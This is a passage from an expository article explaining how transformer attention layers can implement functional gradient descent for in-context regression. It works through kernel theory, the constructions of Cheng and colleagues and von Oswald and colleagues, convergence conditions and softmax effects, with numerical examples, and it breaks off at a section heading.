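# Transformer layers as steps of functional gradient descent, and what this says about learned computation

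## Background: attention layers, learning from a prompt, and gradient descent on functions

A transformer is a neural network that represents a sequence of items as a sequence of vectors and changes those vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vectors it received. Gradient descent, the standard method for minimising a function, also adds small corrections to a current state, and since 2022 researchers have studied how far this resemblance goes. For some settings of a transformer's weights, one layer performs exactly one step of functional gradient descent, a form of gradient descent that adjusts a whole function by adding another function to it at each step.

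That result is about what a transformer can compute. Two separate questions are whether training produces such weights and whether a particular trained model, such as a commercial language model, works this way when given a prompt. Evidence on any one of these three questions doesn't settle the other two.

### A transformer layer as an addition

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network first assigns each token a vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation, using vectors of 512 numbers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

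Write h_i for the vector at position i. The attention block multiplies h_i by three learned matrices and so obtains a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. To update position j, it takes the dot product of q_j with every key and turns the resulting scores into weights:

a_ji = exp(q_j · k_i / √d_k) / Σ_m exp(q_j · k_m / √d_k)

The output at position j is the weighted sum Σ_i a_ji v_i. The weights come from softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, called the softmax normaliser. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores are divided by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key, because they would otherwise grow with d_k and push nearly all the weight onto one position. With queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices, the computation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V. A language model also masks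 the scores so that no position receives anything from later ones.

Vaswani and colleagues run eight of these computations, or heads, side by side in each layer. The MLP then applies two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinearity between them: MLP(h) = max(0, hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. Leaving normalisation aside, a full layer amounts to two additions:

h_j ← h_j + (attention output at j)

h_j ← h_j + MLP(h_j)

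In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector h_j the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. The heads within a layer also contribute by addition. The usual formula joins their outputs end to end and multiplies by one large matrix, which gives the same result as multiplying each output by its own slice of that matrix and summing. Elhage and colleagues leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors, because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights except for a variable scale factor. This simplification is reasonable for their purpose, but the scale factor matters more when calculating the exact size of a step.

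To show that a layer's update is a gradient step, one has to name a loss, a variable and some data, and then show that the update is the negative gradient of that loss. The additive form alone is weak evidence, because one can write any sequence of states as a starting point plus a series of differences.

### Learning from a prompt with fixed weights

In the case that matters most here, the data come from the prompt. If a prompt lists the French words "maison" and "chat" with their English translations, followed by "chien" alone, a language model tends to continue with "dog". Predicting from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

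Translation is too messy for exact analysis, so theorists mostly study regression. A prompt holds n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n), where each x_i is a vector and each label y_i is a number, followed by a query x whose label the model has to predict. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) made this a standard test bed in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* In their simplest task, the inputs have 20 coordinates and the labels follow a linear rule, y_i = w · x_i. Because a new w is drawn at random for every prompt, the model cannot store it in its weights and has to infer it from the examples. A trained transformer did this about as well as least squares, the best possible method for the task.

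Garg and colleagues also observe that when the examples are fixed and only the query x varies, the model's output is a function of x. Much of the later theory depends on this observation. It means that a transformer with fixed weights maps a set of examples to a predictor, so one can ask what predictor it has built after each layer.

The layout of the prompt affects how easy that question is to answer. Garg and colleagues give each input and each label its own token. *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (Cheng, Chen and Sra, 2023) puts each input and its label into a single token, with the input on top and the label in one extra coordinate at the bottom, called the label slot. The query's label slot starts at zero and, after the last layer, contains the prediction, up to a sign.

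### A kernel and the functions it builds

Gradient descent on the predictor itself requires a way to measure the size of a change to a function, and a kernel provides one. A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. It must also be positive semidefinite, meaning that the double sum Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j K(x_i, x_j) is nonnegative for all points x_i and all numbers w_i. From here on, K denotes the kernel, not the matrix of keys.

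Take inputs on a line and the Gaussian kernel K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide, 0.61 when they lie one unit apart, 0.14 at two units and 0.01 at three. Hold x′ fixed, and K(·, x′) is a bell-shaped bump centred on x′, where the dot marks the argument left free. Adding up bumps of different heights gives functions of the form

f(·) = Σ_j w_j K(·, x_j)

These sums, together with their limits, make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. The inner product of two bumps K(·, x) and K(·, x′) is K(x, x′), and the rule extends to sums term by term (Wei, Yang and Wainwright, 2017, *Early stopping for kernel boosting algorithms*). The squared norm of f is then ‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j K(x_i, x_j), which is why this double sum must never be negative.

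From the rule for bumps follows the property that gives the space its name:

⟨f, K(·, x)⟩ = f(x)

The inner product of f with the bump at x equals the value of f at x. For a sum of bumps f = Σ_j w_j K(·, x_j), we have ⟨f, K(·, x)⟩ = Σ_j w_j K(x_j, x) = f(x).

A function's norm limits how much its values can differ between similar inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most ‖f‖ times √(K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′)). Under the Gaussian kernel, a function of norm 1 can change by at most 0.10 between two points a tenth of a unit apart, but by up to 1.41 between points three units apart. The limit depends on the kernel. Wei and colleagues run experiments with 1 + min(x, x′), whose "bump" at x′ rises in a straight line up to x′ and then stays flat.

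The exponential kernel exp(⟨x, x′⟩/σ²) is the closest to attention because it has the same form as the numerator of a softmax weight when queries and keys are rescaled inputs. Cheng and colleagues point out that for inputs of length 1 it equals the Gaussian kernel up to a constant factor, so for those inputs it is also a bump centered on x′.

### The gradient of a loss on functions

Let f be the current predictor and measure its fit to the prompt by the squared loss

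L(f) = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)²

The ordinary gradient of a function of several numbers records how the function responds to a small nudge in each direction. The functional gradient does the same for nudges to f, and *Scalable Kernel Methods via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (2014) defines it as the linear term in the change of the objective when f moves a small distance ε in the direction of another function g. Expanding the square gives

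L(f + εg) = L(f) + ε Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) g(x_i) + (ε²/2) Σ_i g(x_i)²

By the reproducing property, g(x_i) = ⟨g, K(·, x_i)⟩, so the linear term equals ε ⟨Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) K(·, x_i), g⟩. This holds for every direction g, and the function on the left of the inner product is therefore the gradient. A step of size δ against it yields the update on which everything later depends:

f_new(·) = f(·) + δ Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) K(·, x_i)

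The factor y_i − f(x_i) is the prediction error on example i. Each gradient step places a bump on every example, scales it by that error, and adds all the bumps to f. In *Scalable Statistical Inference in Non-parametric Least Squares*, Liu, Shang and Yang (2023) derive the step the same way for the expected loss over random data, then use one example per step.

To illustrate the update, suppose the prompt has two examples, one at x = 0 with label 1 and one at x = 3 with label −1. The query is x = 1, the kernel is Gaussian, δ is 0.5, and the predictor starts at zero everywhere.

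| | Prediction at x = 0 (label 1) | Prediction at x = 3 (label −1) | Prediction at the query x = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one step | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| After two steps | 0.74 | −0.74 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

No example lies at x = 1, and yet the prediction there moves. The query is one unit from the first example and two from the second, so it picks up 0.61 of the upward correction and 0.14 of the downward one. With more steps it settles at about 0.48. A query at x = 10 would stay at practically zero, because neither bump reaches that far. (A step size above about 2.02 would make the errors grow from step to step.)

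The spreading comes from the inner product. If functions were measured by the integral of their square, as is common elsewhere in mathematics, a change at a single point would have size zero, and the "gradient" of f(x_i) would have to be an infinitely thin spike at x_i. *A Sieve Stochastic Gradient Descent Estimator for Online Nonparametric Regression* (2021) encounters this problem as a series that fails to converge, and notes that the RKHS inner product avoids it because the gradient of f(x) is then the ordinary function K(x, ·). A spike would also be useless for prediction, because it would correct the error on an example without changing the prediction for any new query. In an RKHS, a function that rises sharply at one point must have a large norm, so the direction of steepest descent also changes the function at nearby points.

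Some years before the work on transformers, Xu, Ton and colleagues (2019) built this two-part update into *MetaFun*, a neural network system for learning new tasks from a few labelled examples. The network first computes a correction at each example, then pools the corrections into a change to the whole function, weighting them by either a Gaussian-type kernel or softmax attention. With a fixed kernel, corrections equal to the gradient of the loss, and no further decoding, the procedure is exactly functional gradient descent. Xu, Ton and colleagues treated attention as an optional replacement for the kernel, while later researchers started from attention and asked when it amounts to a kernel.

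When the kernel is the plain dot product ⟨x, x′⟩, every function in the space has the form f(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩. Cheng and colleagues show that the update above then follows the same path as ordinary gradient descent on the vector θ in linear regression. Functional gradient descent therefore extends the ordinary method to nonlinear functions without needing an explicit parameter vector, which for the Gaussian kernel would have infinitely many entries.

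Papers differ in how they write the step. Cheng and colleagues use the squared loss without the ½, and they use "gradient" to mean the direction of steepest descent scaled to norm 1. Both choices change only the step size δ. Classification needs one function per class, and the difference between the true class indicator (1 or 0) and the predicted probability replaces the prediction error. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) works this out for labelled examples in a prompt, starting from functions equal to zero.

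The number of steps is also a choice, and more steps are not always better. In simulations with 100 noisy data points, Wei and colleagues find that the distance to the true function falls to a minimum and then rises as the predictor begins to fit the noise. Stopping early limits this overfitting, as an explicit penalty on ‖f‖ does in other methods. If every layer is one step, a transformer's depth sets the maximum number of steps, whatever the prompt.

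### The gradient descent that trains the weights

Training a transformer also uses ordinary gradient descent, which is easy to confuse with gradient descent on functions. Training updates the model's weights. Garg and colleagues, for example, adjusted the 9.5 million weights of their model over 500,000 steps, each using a batch of 64 random prompts, to reduce its average prediction error across prompts. Software computed the gradients by differentiating through the whole network. The weights stayed fixed after training.

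Functional gradient descent, if it happens, happens after training and starts anew for each prompt. It updates the predictor f using a loss over only the n labelled examples in that prompt. No software needs to differentiate anything at this stage, because the gradient of the squared loss has a closed form, a sum of prediction errors times similarities. Attention already computes sums of values times similarities, and a suitable choice of weights can make the two sums equal.

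The two losses also use different labels. The prompt loss uses y₁ to y_n, which are in the model's input. The training loss compares the prediction with the query's true label, which the model never receives. Training can thus favour weights that implement gradient descent on the prompt loss, to the extent that this helps predict the query's label. Whether training does so in practice is an empirical question.

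### Three claims about layers and descent

Researchers have made at least three claims that sound like "each layer takes a gradient step".

- **Layers descend a loss on the prompt's examples.** Cheng and colleagues prove this for particular weights: the variable is the predictor f, and the loss is its squared error on the labelled pairs in the prompt.
- **Layers move the hidden state down the gradient of the model's own output loss.** Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) argue this in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* for residual networks, image classifiers whose layers also add their outputs to a running state. The variable is that state, and the loss compares the network's final answer with the correct one.
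- **Layers are boosting rounds fitted to the training set.** Boosting builds a strong predictor as a sum of simple ones, and Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, train the blocks of a residual network one after another in that spirit. Ordinary transformers train all their layers together.

These settings are easy to confuse because, under squared loss, the negative gradient with respect to a prediction is always the label minus the prediction, so similar formulas appear in all of them. Jastrzębski and colleagues note the similarity between their result and gradient boosting. *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (2026) observes that Cheng and colleagues did not connect their theorem to boosting.

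The claims differ in where the labels are. For descent on the prompt's examples, the labels are in the input, and every layer can use them. The output loss depends on the right answer to the current input, which the network does not have when it makes a prediction. Its blocks can at best have learned updates that tend to reduce this loss, and researchers check this by using the right answer to compute the gradient. In boosting, the training labels are used to fit each block but not afterwards. An image classifier of the kind that Jastrzębski and colleagues studied receives no labelled examples with the picture, so it has no prompt loss to descend, however closely its blocks' updates follow the gradient of the output loss.

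## Weights that make one attention layer exactly one gradient step

For an attention layer to take a gradient step of size δ, its scores must match the kernel's similarities and its values must match the prediction errors on the examples. The scores match if the kernel computes them. Matching the values is harder because the prompt contains labels rather than errors, and the errors change with every step. Cheng and colleagues solve this by having each layer overwrite the labels with the remaining errors, which the next layer needs as its values.

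### The tokens and the weights

The prompt consists of n + 1 tokens: the examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n) and the query (x, 0). Each token has d coordinates for the input and one for the label. The query's label coordinate is 0, which matches a predictor that starts at zero everywhere.

Write h_j for the whole token at position j and x_j for its first d coordinates. The layer is

h_j ← h_j + Σ_i K(Bx_i, Cx_j) V h_i

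where i runs over the n examples. B and C are the query and key matrices, and V is the value matrix. Compared with attention in a language model, a kernel replaces softmax, only the input coordinates enter the scores, and no token receives anything from the query's token.

The construction sets B and C to the identity matrix. V is zero everywhere except in its bottom-right corner, which contains −δ. Multiplying a token by this V wipes out the input and leaves −δ times the label slot, so the layer never changes an input. If u_j denotes the number in the label slot at position j, one layer performs

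u_j ← u_j − δ Σ_i K(x_i, x_j) u_i

at all n examples at once. The query's slot u changes by the same rule, with x in place of x_j. For inputs with 20 coordinates such a layer has 1,241 weights, and the construction leaves only one of them free, the step size δ.

### Why the label slots contain the errors

Let f_l be the predictor after l gradient steps, starting from f₀ = 0:

f_{l+1}(·) = f_l(·) + δ Σ_i (y_i − f_l(x_i)) K(·, x_i)

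One can prove by induction that after l layers, the slot of example j contains y_j − f_l(x_j) and the query's slot contains −f_l(x).

Before the first layer the slots contain y_j and 0. Both are correct, because f₀ is zero. Now suppose the claim is true after l layers. Every u_i in the layer's sum then equals the prediction error y_i − f_l(x_i), and the slot of example j becomes

y_j − f_l(x_j) − δ Σ_i (y_i − f_l(x_i)) K(x_i, x_j) = y_j − f_{l+1}(x_j)

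The query's slot becomes

−f_l(x) − δ Σ_i (y_i − f_l(x_i)) K(x_i, x) = −f_{l+1}(x)

The claim is therefore true after l + 1 layers, and so at every depth. This is Proposition 1 of Cheng and colleagues, and it works for any kernel and any set of examples. Mishra, Patel and Tewari (2025), in *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent*, write out the same induction at greater length for prompts whose inputs and outputs are whole functions, such as the state of a physical system at two different times. (Readers who check either proof should know that one printed line has the prediction at the query where the sum needs the prediction at example i.)

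The minus sign in the query's slot appears because the layer uses the same weights at every position. At each example, the layer subtracts the prediction from the label. It does the same subtraction in the query's slot, but that slot starts with no label, so it ends up holding the negative of the prediction. Multiplying this by −1 once, after the last layer, gives the prediction.

The network has only the values of the function f_l at the n + 1 inputs in the prompt. No layer stores f_l itself or a list of its coefficients. But f_l is still well defined as a function, because the examples' slots don't depend on the query. Running the same layers with a different query gives the value of the same f_l at another point.

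This is also why no token may receive anything from the query. The query's slot is zero in the first layer, so including it would make no difference there. From the second layer on, the slot contains the negative of a prediction, not an error on an example, so adding it to the sums would corrupt every slot.

### A prompt with two examples

Suppose the two examples have similarity 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, so the matrix of similarities between examples, also written K, is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The query has similarity 0.8 with the first example and 0.3 with the second. The labels are 1 and −1, and δ is 0.5.

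In the first layer, the slot of example 1 becomes 1 − 0.5 × (1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1)) = 0.75. The query's slot becomes 0 − 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1)) = −0.25, which corresponds to a prediction of 0.25. Later layers repeat the calculation with the updated values.

| Layers | Slot of example 1 | Slot of example 2 | Query's slot | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
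| 2 | 0.5625 | −0.5625 | −0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| 3 | 0.4219 | −0.4219 | −0.5781 | 0.5781 |
| l | 0.75^l | −0.75^l | −(1 − 0.75^l) | 1 − 0.75^l |

Each layer removes the same fraction of the remaining error, a quarter, because (1, −1) is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 0.5. The prediction therefore approaches 1. Kernel regression without a penalty gives the same answer directly by solving Kw = y. The solution is w = (2, −2), so the prediction is 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.

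How fast the same layers converge depends on the labels. If both labels are 1, multiplying by K gives 1.5 × (1, 1), and each layer removes three quarters of the remaining error. The prediction is 0.55 after one layer and 0.69 after two, and it approaches 0.73 with more layers. Two layers therefore cover 94% of the distance, compared with 44% when the labels are 1 and −1. Gradient descent fits what similar examples have in common faster than it fits the differences between them.

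The example also shows why the query should be excluded from the sources. If K(x, x) is 1, including it would make the second layer predict 0.31 instead of 0.44, and the two errors, which should be equal in size, would be 0.66 and −0.53.

### One step size for all prompts

The table uses ordinary gradient steps, which shrink as the errors shrink. Cheng and colleagues instead scale the descent direction to norm 1, so their step length equals δ times the norm of the gradient. That norm is √(Σ_i Σ_j u_i u_j K(x_i, x_j)), which is 1 at the start of the example and 0.75 after one layer. A fixed δ of 0.5 therefore gives step lengths of 0.5 and then 0.375. If the labels were 2 and −2, the same weights would give step lengths of 1 and then 0.75.

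As written, Proposition 1 guarantees only that suitable step sizes exist for each prompt, so the weights might have to change with the prompt. In-context learning keeps the weights fixed across prompts. Ordinary gradient steps meet this requirement, because one value of δ gives exact gradient descent on every prompt.

### The linear case came first

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, had already found such weights for linear regression. They begin with a linear model Wx and an observation about its loss. If a gradient step changes W by ΔW, the new error on an example is

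(W + ΔW)x_i − y_i = Wx_i − (y_i − ΔWx_i)

Subtracting ΔWx_i from each label y_i therefore has the same effect on the loss as adding ΔW to W. A network with fixed weights can change the labels this way because they are part of its input.

Their layer uses attention without softmax, so the score between two tokens is a plain dot product. The key and query matrices keep the input and drop the label. The value matrix computes W₀x_i − y_i, where W₀ is the initial linear model. A final projection multiplies the result by η/N, the learning rate divided by the number of examples. The query's slot starts at −W₀x. When W₀ is zero, this is the construction above with K(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩ and δ = η/N. The linear version is slightly more general because it allows a nonzero starting model and vector labels.

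The two-dimensional inputs x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.866), with the query (0.8, −0.115), reproduce the numbers in the table. The dot product of x₁ and x₂ is 0.5, and their dot products with the query are 0.8 and 0.3. Ordinary gradient descent on a parameter vector θ moves from (0, 0) to (0.25, −0.43) in one step and eventually reaches (1, −1.73). The dot product of θ with the query is 0.25 after the first step and 1 in the limit. The transformer produces these same predictions, although θ appears nowhere in it.

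Von Oswald and colleagues compare their weights with a construction that Akyürek and colleagues published in parallel, which uses several successive transformer layers, including MLPs, for a single step of gradient descent. A construction that needs only one attention layer is much easier to look for in a trained model. The individual matrices are still not unique, because doubling all the keys and halving all the queries leaves every score unchanged, and the value matrix and the projection can be rescaled in a similar way. Only the products of these matrices can therefore be compared with the construction.

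### Which scores and which losses keep the step exact

Moving from linear to nonlinear regression only requires replacing the dot product with another kernel. For the exponential kernel exp(⟨x, x′⟩/σ²), Cheng and colleagues set the query and key matrices to the identity divided by σ and exponentiate the dot products. Standard attention also divides by the softmax normaliser, which makes the step inexact.

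The scores do have to form a kernel. ReLU scores, max(0, ⟨x, x′⟩), are a common alternative to softmax, but Cheng and colleagues note that Proposition 1 does not cover them because they are not positive semidefinite. Without this property, errors can grow from layer to layer, as they do for eight inputs spaced evenly around the unit circle and labelled 1 and −1 in turn. Each input has a score of 1 with itself, 0.71 with each of its two neighbours, and 0 with the rest. At an example labelled 1, the sum is 1 − 0.71 − 0.71, or about −0.41. Subtracting δ times this number moves the slot further from zero, so the errors grow by a factor of 1 + 0.41δ in every layer, however small δ is.

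The proof also depends on the squared loss. Its error, y_i − f(x_i), is linear in the prediction, so subtracting the change in the prediction from the old error gives the new error. This does not hold for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, because its error contains a softmax of the class scores, which a layer that only adds weighted sums of old errors cannot recompute.

For this reason, *Softmax ≥ Linear* proves an exact result for classification only for a single step from the zero function. With five classes, each class starts with a predicted probability of 0.2 on every example. These equal probabilities shift all the query's class scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the final probabilities, so the layer can use the labels alone as its values. After one step, the predicted probabilities differ between examples, and the labels alone are no longer enough.

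Wang, Convertino and colleagues (2025), in *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, extend exact computation beyond the first step by using a larger block, in which a self-attention layer is followed by a cross-attention layer that takes its queries from one set of vectors and its keys and values from another. A stack of these blocks performs several exact steps of functional gradient descent on categorical labels. The steps can therefore be exact for classification too, but with a more complex architecture.

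### Many layers and the best possible prediction

Gradient descent on the prompt's examples is useful only if it also predicts the query's label. Whether it does depends on how the labels are generated. Proposition 2 of Cheng and colleagues covers the most favourable case, where the labels come from a Gaussian process. This means that y₁, …, y_n and the query's label are jointly normal with mean zero, and the covariance of any two labels is the kernel value of their inputs. Similar inputs therefore tend to have similar labels.

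Write s for the list of similarities between the query and the examples. The formula for conditional normal distributions gives the expected label of the query, given the labels in the prompt, as

sᵀK⁻¹y

This is the Bayes predictor, which has the smallest expected squared error of all predictors. Kernel regression gives the same predictor.

To see that the layers approach it, collect the examples' slots into a vector. One layer multiplies this vector by I − δK, so after l layers the errors are (I − δK)^l y. The prediction is the accumulated sum

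f_l(x) = δ sᵀ [I + (I − δK) + … + (I − δK)^{l−1}] y

The bracket is a geometric series of matrices. If it converges, δ times its sum is K⁻¹, and the prediction tends to sᵀK⁻¹y.

Convergence depends on the step size. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, each layer multiplies the error by 1 − δλ, so the error shrinks only when δ is between 0 and 2/λ. For this to hold for every eigenvalue, δ must be between 0 and 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. K must also be invertible, which rules out two examples with the same input.

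Cheng and colleagues' printed proof instead requires δ to be smaller than the norm of K, which is λ_max. The two-example prompt is a counterexample. Its K has eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5, so the printed condition allows a step of 1.4, while the true limit is 1.33. If both labels are 1, a step of 1.4 multiplies the errors by −1.1 in every layer, and the predictions swing more and more widely. Mishra and colleagues state the correct condition in an equivalent form, requiring I − δK to have norm below 1.

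The weights fix the step size, but λ_max varies with the prompt. For a kernel with K(x, x) = 1, the eigenvalues add up to n, and λ_max is close to n when all the inputs are nearly alike. A step size below 2/n is therefore safe for every prompt with n examples. On a much longer prompt, the iteration may diverge with the same weights, even if every layer still takes an exact gradient step.

Convergence can also be slow. If two examples have a similarity of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 0.01 and 1.99, and even the best fixed step size removes only 1% of the slowest error per layer, so halving that error takes about 69 layers. The effect on expected loss is smaller than this suggests, because the slowest error is in the difference between the two labels, and a Gaussian process with this kernel rarely gives nearly identical inputs very different labels. Cheng and colleagues caution that their result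 is about the limit of many layers and that other scores may do better in a network with few layers.

Even the best possible prediction can be inaccurate. If K(x, x) is 1 in the two-example prompt, the query's label has an expected value of 1 and a variance of 0.35, which no method can reduce without more examples. Using the wrong kernel increases the expected squared error. For example, if the attention scores are the squares of the true similarities, which also form a valid kernel, the prediction tends to 0.73 instead of 1, and the expected squared error over labels from the true process rises from 0.35 to 0.38. The increase is small here because the two kernels roughly agree on which example is closer to the query.

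Noise in the labels also creates a mismatch. If each label contains independent noise of variance σ², kernel ridge regression with λ = σ² gives the best prediction, sᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y. The construction's limit fits the noise exactly, so stopping early can help here too.

Mishra and colleagues test the constructed weights numerically, without training, in their setting where inputs and outputs are functions. They generate data from four kernels and average the results over 50 random draws. The loss falls from layer to layer when the attention scores match the kernel that generated the data, and deep networks with matching scores do best. Because the weights come from the theorem, the test confirms that the algebra works when implemented but gives no evidence about what a trained model does.

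### Several heads add their kernels

The heads in an attention layer add their outputs, and a sum of kernels is again a kernel. Proposition 3 combines these two facts. Let head s compute its scores with a kernel K_s after multiplying all inputs by a matrix G_s, and give every head the same value matrix as before. The layer as a whole then takes an exact gradient step for the kernel

K_sum(x, x′) = Σ_s K_s(G_s x, G_s x′)

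The same induction applies, since all heads use the same errors and write to the same slots. If the labels come from a Gaussian process with the summed kernel, the prediction again converges to the Bayes predictor as layers are added. The heads may also have different step sizes, which weight the kernels in the sum. The ratios between step sizes must stay the same from layer to layer, or successive steps will use different kernels.

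The matrices G_s let heads work on different parts of the input. Cheng and colleagues give an example with five input coordinates, in which one head applies the linear kernel to the first two and another applies the exponential kernel to the other three. The resulting functions are sums of a linear part and a nonlinear part, so neither head could represent them alone.

Cheng and colleagues conclude from this result that a single multi-head transformer can predict almost optimally for many kinds of data without knowing the kind in advance. This claim goes further than the proof, because Proposition 3 chooses the matrices and step sizes to fit one particular summed kernel. In the accompanying experiments, they also retrain the network for each kind of data, keeping the same architecture but learning new weights.

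### What the proof assumes

Proposition 1 needs all of the following conditions.

| Assumption | Role in the proof |
|---|---|
| Each token contains one input and its label, in separate coordinates | The value matrix can pick out the label slot |
| The label slots start at y_i for the examples and 0 for the query | The slots match the predictor f₀ = 0 |
| Scores depend only on the input coordinates | Similarities stay fixed while the label slots change |
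| No layer changes the inputs | Every layer uses the same kernel matrix |
| Scores equal a kernel, without softmax | The update is a gradient in that kernel's RKHS |
| Each example receives values from all examples, and no token receives any from the query | The sums contain every error and nothing else |
| No MLP blocks | Nothing else changes the slots |
| No layer normalisation | The errors keep their scale between layers |
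| Squared loss | Adding a weighted sum of old errors gives the new errors |

Proposition 2 further assumes labels from a Gaussian process with the matching kernel, an invertible K, a step size below 2/λ_max, and unlimited depth.

A standard transformer can meet some of these conditions through its weights alone. Setting the output matrix of an MLP block to zero switches the block off, and zeros in the value matrix keep the inputs fixed. But no choice of weights entirely removes softmax, layer normalisation or the mask in a language model, because these are part of the architecture. The mask prevents early examples from receiving anything from later ones.

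The construction needs each input and its label in the same token, but language models, like the models of Garg and colleagues, receive them at separate positions. Von Oswald and colleagues give weights for a preliminary attention layer, with or without softmax, that copies each label into the token of the input before it. The layer uses position vectors attached to the tokens to match each token's query to the key of the next token. The regression construction then needs further attention heads to set some leftover tokens to zero.

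### Existence is a weak form of evidence

Cheng and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but their proof doesn't show whether training finds them. The existence of these weights also doesn't single out gradient descent, because transformers can implement many other procedures. In 2023, Bai, Chen and colleagues proved that transformers can perform least squares, ridge regression, the Lasso (a form of regression that favours sparse solutions) and gradient descent on two-layer neural networks, all from examples in the prompt.

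Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a broader version of this problem at the start of their paper. Many neural networks are Turing complete, so with enough resources they can in principle carry out any computation. Cheng and colleagues find transformers distinctive because a very simple setting of the weights is enough to implement gradient-based learning.

The construction has one free number per layer, and it can be the same number in every layer. By continuity, small errors in the weights cause only small errors in the step, so training could approach the construction gradually. This makes it a much more plausible outcome of training than a solution that depended on thousands of exact values.

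Part of the simplicity, however, comes from the setting. Cheng, Chen and Sra work with tokens that already pair inputs with labels, attention scores that already equal a kernel, and layers without MLPs or normalisation. In a language model, some of the weights would first have to produce these conditions, so the full description of a gradient step would be longer.

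## What softmax, masking and MLP blocks change

The exact construction leaves out softmax, the causal mask and MLP blocks, and a language model has all three. Adding softmax or the mask changes the prediction for the query, though the errors on the examples still shrink towards zero. MLPs can undo the effect of softmax, but the known method needs a deeper and wider network.

### Softmax changes the limit as well as the step size

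Suppose a layer keeps the weights of the exact construction for the exponential kernel but uses standard softmax attention. Softmax then divides every update at an input x by the sum of the similarities between x and the examples. Cheng and colleagues write the resulting step as

f_new(x) = f(x) + δ τ(x) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) K(x, x_i), where τ(x) = 1 / Σ_j K(x, x_j)

Because τ(x) varies with x, it changes the correction's shape as a function of x. An input close to many examples has a large sum and receives a smaller update than an isolated one. If τ(x) were constant, it would only rescale δ, multiplying the whole correction by one number as a step size does.

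In the two-example prompt, the examples have labels 1 and −1 and a similarity of 0.5 with each other, the query has similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 with them, and δ is 0.5. Softmax divides the similarities by their sum, which is 1.5 at each example and 1.1 at the query. Each layer now multiplies the errors at the examples by 1 − 0.5 × 0.5/1.5 = 5/6, so they still shrink toward zero. At the query, the first layer adds 0.5 × 0.5/1.1 = 0.227, and each later layer adds 5/6 of what the previous one added. The prediction therefore approaches 0.227 × 6, or about 1.36, whereas kernel regression predicts 1.

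| Layers | Prediction, exact step | Prediction, softmax step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.14 |
| Limit | 1 | 1.36 |

For three layers the two networks are almost indistinguishable. The softmax network passes the correct value between layers 7 and 8 and keeps going.

It can end in the wrong place because nothing pulls the query's slot back. Once the errors on the examples are zero, no layer changes the slot any more, whatever number it contains. The final value therefore depends on how much each layer added along the way, and softmax scaled those additions by 1/1.1 at the query but by 1/1.5 at the examples. In general, if D is the diagonal matrix of the examples' sums and d(x) is the query's sum, the prediction tends to

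sᵀK⁻¹Dy / d(x)

instead of sᵀK⁻¹y. The two agree when all the sums are equal, which is roughly the case for a query in the middle of evenly spread examples.

Elsewhere the difference can be large. For the earlier prompt, with labels 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 3 and a Gaussian kernel, the exact construction predicts practically zero for a query at x = 10. Softmax puts nearly all the weight on the nearer example, however far away it is, and the prediction tends to −1.02. Softmax also reproduces constant labels. If both labels in the two-example prompt are 1, the prediction tends to 1 instead of 0.73, although 0.73 is the better guess for labels from a zero-mean Gaussian process. Over all labels from that process, the expected squared error is 0.43 in the softmax limit and 0.35 for the best predictor.

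Cheng and colleagues note that softmax scores are not a kernel, so their Proposition 1 doesn't cover them. But a softmax step is exactly a functional gradient step if we use the rescaled kernel K̃(x, x′) = K(x, x′) / (d(x) d(x′)), where d(x) is the softmax denominator, and weight each example's squared error in the prompt loss by d(x_i). The factors d(x_i) then cancel, leaving 1/d(x) in front. A stack of softmax layers therefore performs exact functional gradient descent, but in a function space that depends on the prompt's inputs, whereas in the original result the weights fixed one kernel for all prompts.

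Experiments with trained networks suggest that softmax works well in models with few layers. Cheng and colleagues found that, on labels from a Gaussian process with the exponential kernel, three-layer softmax models predicted better than models with exponential attention when the prompt had six or more examples. With six examples and at least five layers, exponential attention did better. They conjecture that softmax implements an algorithm that needs fewer steps but uses the data less efficiently.

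### One step size for prompts of any length

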